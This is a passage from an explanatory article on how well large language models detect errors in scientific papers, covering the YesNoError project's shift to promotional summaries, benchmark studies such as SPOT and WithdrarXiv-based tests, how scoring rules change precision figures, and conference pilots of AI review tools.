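| Verification | Volunteer experts, private contact with authors | Emails to some authors, planned paid review through ResearchHub |

YesNoError processed about 80 times as many papers as the volunteers, but it did not get much closer to answering Newman's questions. Counting errors requires people to confirm the flags, and both groups had too few. The volunteers' slower approach did less harm when the model was wrong, because they took suspected errors to the authors privately. But YesNoError's public list allowed an outsider such as Brown to take a sample and measure how often it was wrong, which nobody could do with the volunteers' unpublished findings.

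### From finding errors to summarising papers

During 2025 YesNoError moved away from checking the scientific literature, and by July its agent was also checking posts on X. LunarCrush (2025), a service that tracks social media, recorded a case in which the agent gave a post 95 out of 100 and listed as an "error" the poster's unverifiable claim to have exchanged private messages with well-known people. Such a claim may still be true, so YesNoError was using "error" more loosely than before.

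In August the project opened a public beta that focused on new papers in AI and computer science, more than 500 a day. It still offered audits and added key takeaways, practical applications and technical summaries. The team said it was developing a marketplace where researchers would earn tokens for their contributions.

By May 2026 the project's X account, yesnoerror, described itself as "the best way to learn about cutting edge AI research" and mentioned the methods of venture capitalists. Its latest posts were enthusiastic summaries of new papers, including one that called a new method for reconstructing 3D scenes from video "a breakthrough". Each post ended with the token's symbol, and none reported an error.

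The YNE token has lost almost all its value. It had fallen to about $0.02 before Hoffman's praise in early 2025, and by August of that year it traded at $0.0077, giving all YNE a total value of about $7.7 million. CoinDesk's page lists it at $0.00018, or about $180,000 in total, and still describes it as a way to request priority reviews of research papers.

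## Measured tests of error detection, 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, academic researchers had begun to measure how well LLMs catch errors in papers, the question the project's volunteers had set out to answer. Zhang and Abernethy credit the Black Spatula Project as the inspiration for *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025). They propose that LLMs check papers for errors instead of writing full reviews, which would leave human reviewers more time to judge novelty and significance.

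### Finding known errors in withdrawn papers

Like the volunteers, Zhang and Abernethy took their papers from WithdrarXiv. Authors had withdrawn 6,018 of its papers because of critical errors, but many of their withdrawal comments gave no more detail than "some mistakes". The researchers used an LLM to pick out the comments that named a specific error, then removed papers whose error nobody could find by reading the paper alone, such as a bug in the code. They tested a random 245 of the remaining 1,225 papers. About half were in mathematics, and most of the others were in physics or computer science.

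Five reasoning models received the same short prompt, which asked for up to five of the most critical problems in a paper. Each model read the papers as PDFs and then, where possible, as LaTeX source. Two LLM judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each reported problem with the author's reason for withdrawing the paper. A model scored a hit if both judges agreed that it had found that error. The hit rate therefore measures recall for one known error per paper.

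| Model | Hit rate, PDF | Cost per paper, PDF | Hit rate, LaTeX | Cost per paper, LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | $0.064 | 50.6% | $0.077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | $0.157 | 36.3% | $0.217 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | $0.033 | 34.7% | $0.052 |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | $0.038 | 38.8% | $0.043 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | $0.159 | 24.1% | $0.133 |

o3 found about half of the errors, more than any other model. Dividing the cost by the hit rate gives the price of each error found. With LaTeX, the smaller o4-mini was the most cost-effective, at about 11 cents per error. With PDFs, Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly cheaper than o4-mini, at 9 cents against 10. Claude's low score may owe a lot to how it read the files. It reported no problem at all in 65% of the PDFs, and its hit rate more than doubled when it received LaTeX.

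The judging is the weakest part of the design. o3's hit rate would have been 80% with Gemini as the only judge, but 50% with o3 as the only judge. In one case, Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that an unnumbered equation was the faulty equation 13 the author had mentioned. Requiring both judges to agree removed many of these lenient decisions, but it made the final scores depend almost entirely on o3, which was also one of the models being tested.

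### Errors that the authors had admitted

Models scored much lower on SPOT, a benchmark that Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It contains 83 papers from 2024 or later, with 91 errors between them, drawn from WithdrarXiv and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. The researchers kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and human annotators agreed that a reader could find it in the paper. The authors had corrected 59 of the errors and retracted papers over the other 32.

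Ten models each read the papers eight times. o3 did best, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision, and no other model had recall above 6%.

Scores varied widely by type of error. In four attempts, o3 found 63% of the faulty equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images, which make up 27 of the 91 errors. Most of Zhang and Abernethy's papers came from mathematics and physics, which partly explains o3's better score on them.

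Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. o3 caught 18.4% of them in a single attempt and 37.8% at least once in four attempts. A single run that finds no errors is therefore poor evidence that a paper is sound. More runs help, but each one also produces new flags to check. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* gives a hypothetical example in which a model reports ten problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. After ten runs, someone would have to read about 100 flags to find one critical error.

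When calculating precision, SPOT counts every flag that doesn't match a listed error as a false positive, and most of its papers have only one listed error. Judging by its scores, o3 raised about 315 flags in each pass through the 83 papers, or nearly four per paper. If it had found all 91 errors with the same number of flags, its precision would still have been only 29%.

Son and colleagues defended the rule by asking experts to examine flags from o3 and Gemini on a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. The experts found only one real error missing from the list, a surface area given in square centimetres per gram that should have been in square metres. Other flags came from misreading, as when o3 reported a contradiction between two acid concentrations, one from before mixing and the other from after. In the mathematics paper shown in detail, both models criticised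 only the one section that the real error did not affect. Many of o3's unlisted flags were therefore probably wrong, but the sample was too small to show how many.

### Asking people about every flag

*To Err Is Human* instead had people judge each flag on its merits. In its GPT-5 checker, one model looked for objective mistakes, and a second examined each flag and discarded those it rated as wrong. The researchers ran the checker on 2,500 papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

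To estimate precision, the researchers took 60 papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially substantive and reviewed all 316 flags in those papers. They confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation or a typo in a formula. The reviewers considered 86 of the confirmed errors substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. One paper gave a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million, and another contained a proof with a step that did not follow.

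About 27% of the flags were therefore both correct and substantive. Ordinary papers would probably yield a lower share, because the researchers chose these 60 for having at least one potentially substantive flag. The reviewers had also built the checker, so judgments from outside experts would have been more convincing.

To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them on average over three runs. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%). If it misses real errors at a similar rate, the papers contain more mistakes than it flagged.

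### Why precision was 6% in one test and 83% in another

Part of the gap comes from better technology, since GPT-5 was newer than o3 and the checker had a second step for removing false positives. But the scoring also differed. A flag counted as correct in SPOT only if it matched an error that the authors had already admitted, whereas any real mistake counted in the GPT-5 study. If the GPT-5 checker had been scored by SPOT's rule, with one listed error for each of the 60 papers, at most 60 of its 316 flags could have matched. Its precision could not have exceeded 19%, even though people had confirmed 83% of the flags.

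Zhang and Abernethy scored the same flags in several ways, so their results isolate the effect of the question. The two LLM judges compared the flags with the authors' comments and also decided whether each flag was a real problem. The table shows how o3's precision on the PDFs changes with the scoring method. The first row is calculated from o3's hit rate and its average of 4.8 flags per paper.

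| What counts as a correct flag | o3's precision |
|---|---|
| It matches the author's reason for withdrawal | about 10% |
| Both judges consider it a real problem | 29.5% |
| The o3 judge considers it a real problem | 36.9% |
| The Gemini judge considers it a real problem | 55.0% |

Every row uses the same model, prompt and papers. The first row matters most to someone looking for errors serious enough to invalidate a paper, while an author polishing a draft would also want to know about smaller problems. A precision figure means little without the rule for counting a flag as correct.

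### Recall in 2026

The 2025 scores understate what LLMs can do now. Google's test used 26 papers from SPOT containing 29 faulty equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in one pass, and the Paper Assistant Tool, built on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and merges its reports on the segments while checking them against web searches.

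*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* lists these results beside SPOT's original 21.1%. This comparison exaggerates the progress because the older figure covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images, and came from a stricter grader. On SPOT's equations and proofs alone, o3 had already reached 63% in four attempts. The tool's 89.7% is still a large improvement over a single pass by the same model, though the test measured only recall.

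Newer models have found far more errors in clinical studies than human reviewers. The Russian journalist Gomenyuk (2026), in *Large language models detected methodological errors in clinical studies better than people*, describes a study of 15 models led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. The study used papers from an earlier experiment with 607 human reviewers, along with trials from 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error and that the models were less likely to have memorised. The models found between 53% and 99% of the errors, while people found about 27%. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first, finding 99% of the serious errors, and GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%. The two judges, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were Anthropic models, like Claude Opus 5.5, but they worked blind and from a fixed answer key. Gomenyuk gives no figure for false positives.

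In policy research, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured 99% recall with Codex 5.6 Sol on papers that each contained a single error. They measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so the two figures don't describe the performance of a single tool.

AI systems catch a smaller share of planted errors in some other fields. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to know what should be there. Combining systems also combines their false positives, which Litvak did not measure.

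### Which prompts and tools helped

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, November 2026) gave the most careful answer to the volunteers' question about models and prompts. The researchers planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and covered mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems such as contradictions. The researchers put no more than four errors in each altered copy so that it would resemble a real paper.

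The test used three models and two prompts. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and the other was 978 lines of detailed instructions on what to check.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
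| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the mathematical errors in Google's test, but it appeared nearly useless for this work with only the short prompt. Prompt length does not seem to be the deciding factor. A condensed version of the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's astrophysics score to 68.9%, although its machine learning score fell slightly, to 76.1%.

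The prompt also affected whether a model used its tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run programs and download papers under both prompts. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without using these tools, and it found 28.8% of the errors. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts to check calculations and found 61.0%. It did not download any cited papers under either prompt.

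Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, has to retrieve the cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature well in training. Skepthical combines models from three companies, so its overall scores of 70.6% and 76.7% don't show how much its design contributed. Two small models that other groups had trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

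### False positives in 2026

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on clean copies of the same papers. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of sound papers that are flagged. It was below 10% for most systems. Skepthical's rate was 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning.

These figures probably overstate performance. An LLM first set aside flags that were tentative or open to interpretation, and the researchers counted a flag as false only if it was clearly false. LLMs and software made the decisions, and no human checked them. Skepthical's own mathematics module decided whether mathematical flags were correct, which may have favoured Skepthical.

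Mathematical flags were by far the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% for general problems. The 67% figure is hard to reconcile with *To Err Is Human*, which also studied machine-learning papers. Mathematics made up 54% of its checker's flags. If the 316 reviewed flags had the same mix, only about 31% of the mathematical ones were false, even if every false flag was mathematical. The GPT-5 checker may have been better at mathematics, its human reviewers may have been too generous, or the software in the later test may have rejected valid flags. Independent mathematicians could find out which by reviewing both sets of flags.

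Models also differ in how they balance precision against coverage. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals with assessments by 45 scientists. GPT-5.4 had 94% precision but raised only 27% of the points in the human reviews. Claude Opus models had 71–76% precision and raised 38–39% of the points, and Gemini 3.0 models had even lower precision. The older GPT-5.2 raised more of the points than GPT-5.4, so a newer model is not always the better choice. The study covers all kinds of review comments, so its percentages don't apply directly to error detection, but it shows the same trade-off Newman described.

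At the other extreme, some models flag nearly every paper. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. The GPT-5 checker flagged a similar share of AI papers, and most of its flags proved correct on review. The share of papers a tool flags therefore doesn't show whether its flags are accurate.

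Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents are proving adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an LLM rerun the calculations behind articles in five economics journals, using the articles' published data and code. The LLM flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 cases, or 78%. A rerun can expose errors that a reader of the article could not see. But a discrepancy may also come from a different software version or an incomplete set of files, so 78% is not the share of articles with wrong results.

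### Use by conferences

Conferences have started using these tools on a large scale. AAAI, an AI conference, attached a clearly labelled LLM review to every main-track submission for its 2026 meeting. Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors submitting to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in January 2026. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions.

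Google then surveyed the authors, and 124 from STOC and 733 from ICML responded. More than 90% in each group found the feedback very or mostly helpful. In the STOC group, 12% said the tool had found a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix, compared with 35% in the ICML group. One STOC author described an "embarrassingly simple bug" that had gone unnoticed for months and took seven or eight pages of new material to repair.

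The survey also comes closest to measuring false positives in real conference use. Only 56% of the STOC authors and 65% of the ICML authors who responded considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. More than a third of the respondents in each group did not, although *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* calls this a strong positive result. Some reported that the tool had wrongly called a correct proof invalid. Answering the survey was voluntary, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond.

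Many authors still found the feedback helpful, probably because they could easily dismiss bad flags on their own drafts. Neither pilot gave the tool's reports to reviewers, who would find it much harder to recognise a bad flag on someone else's proof.
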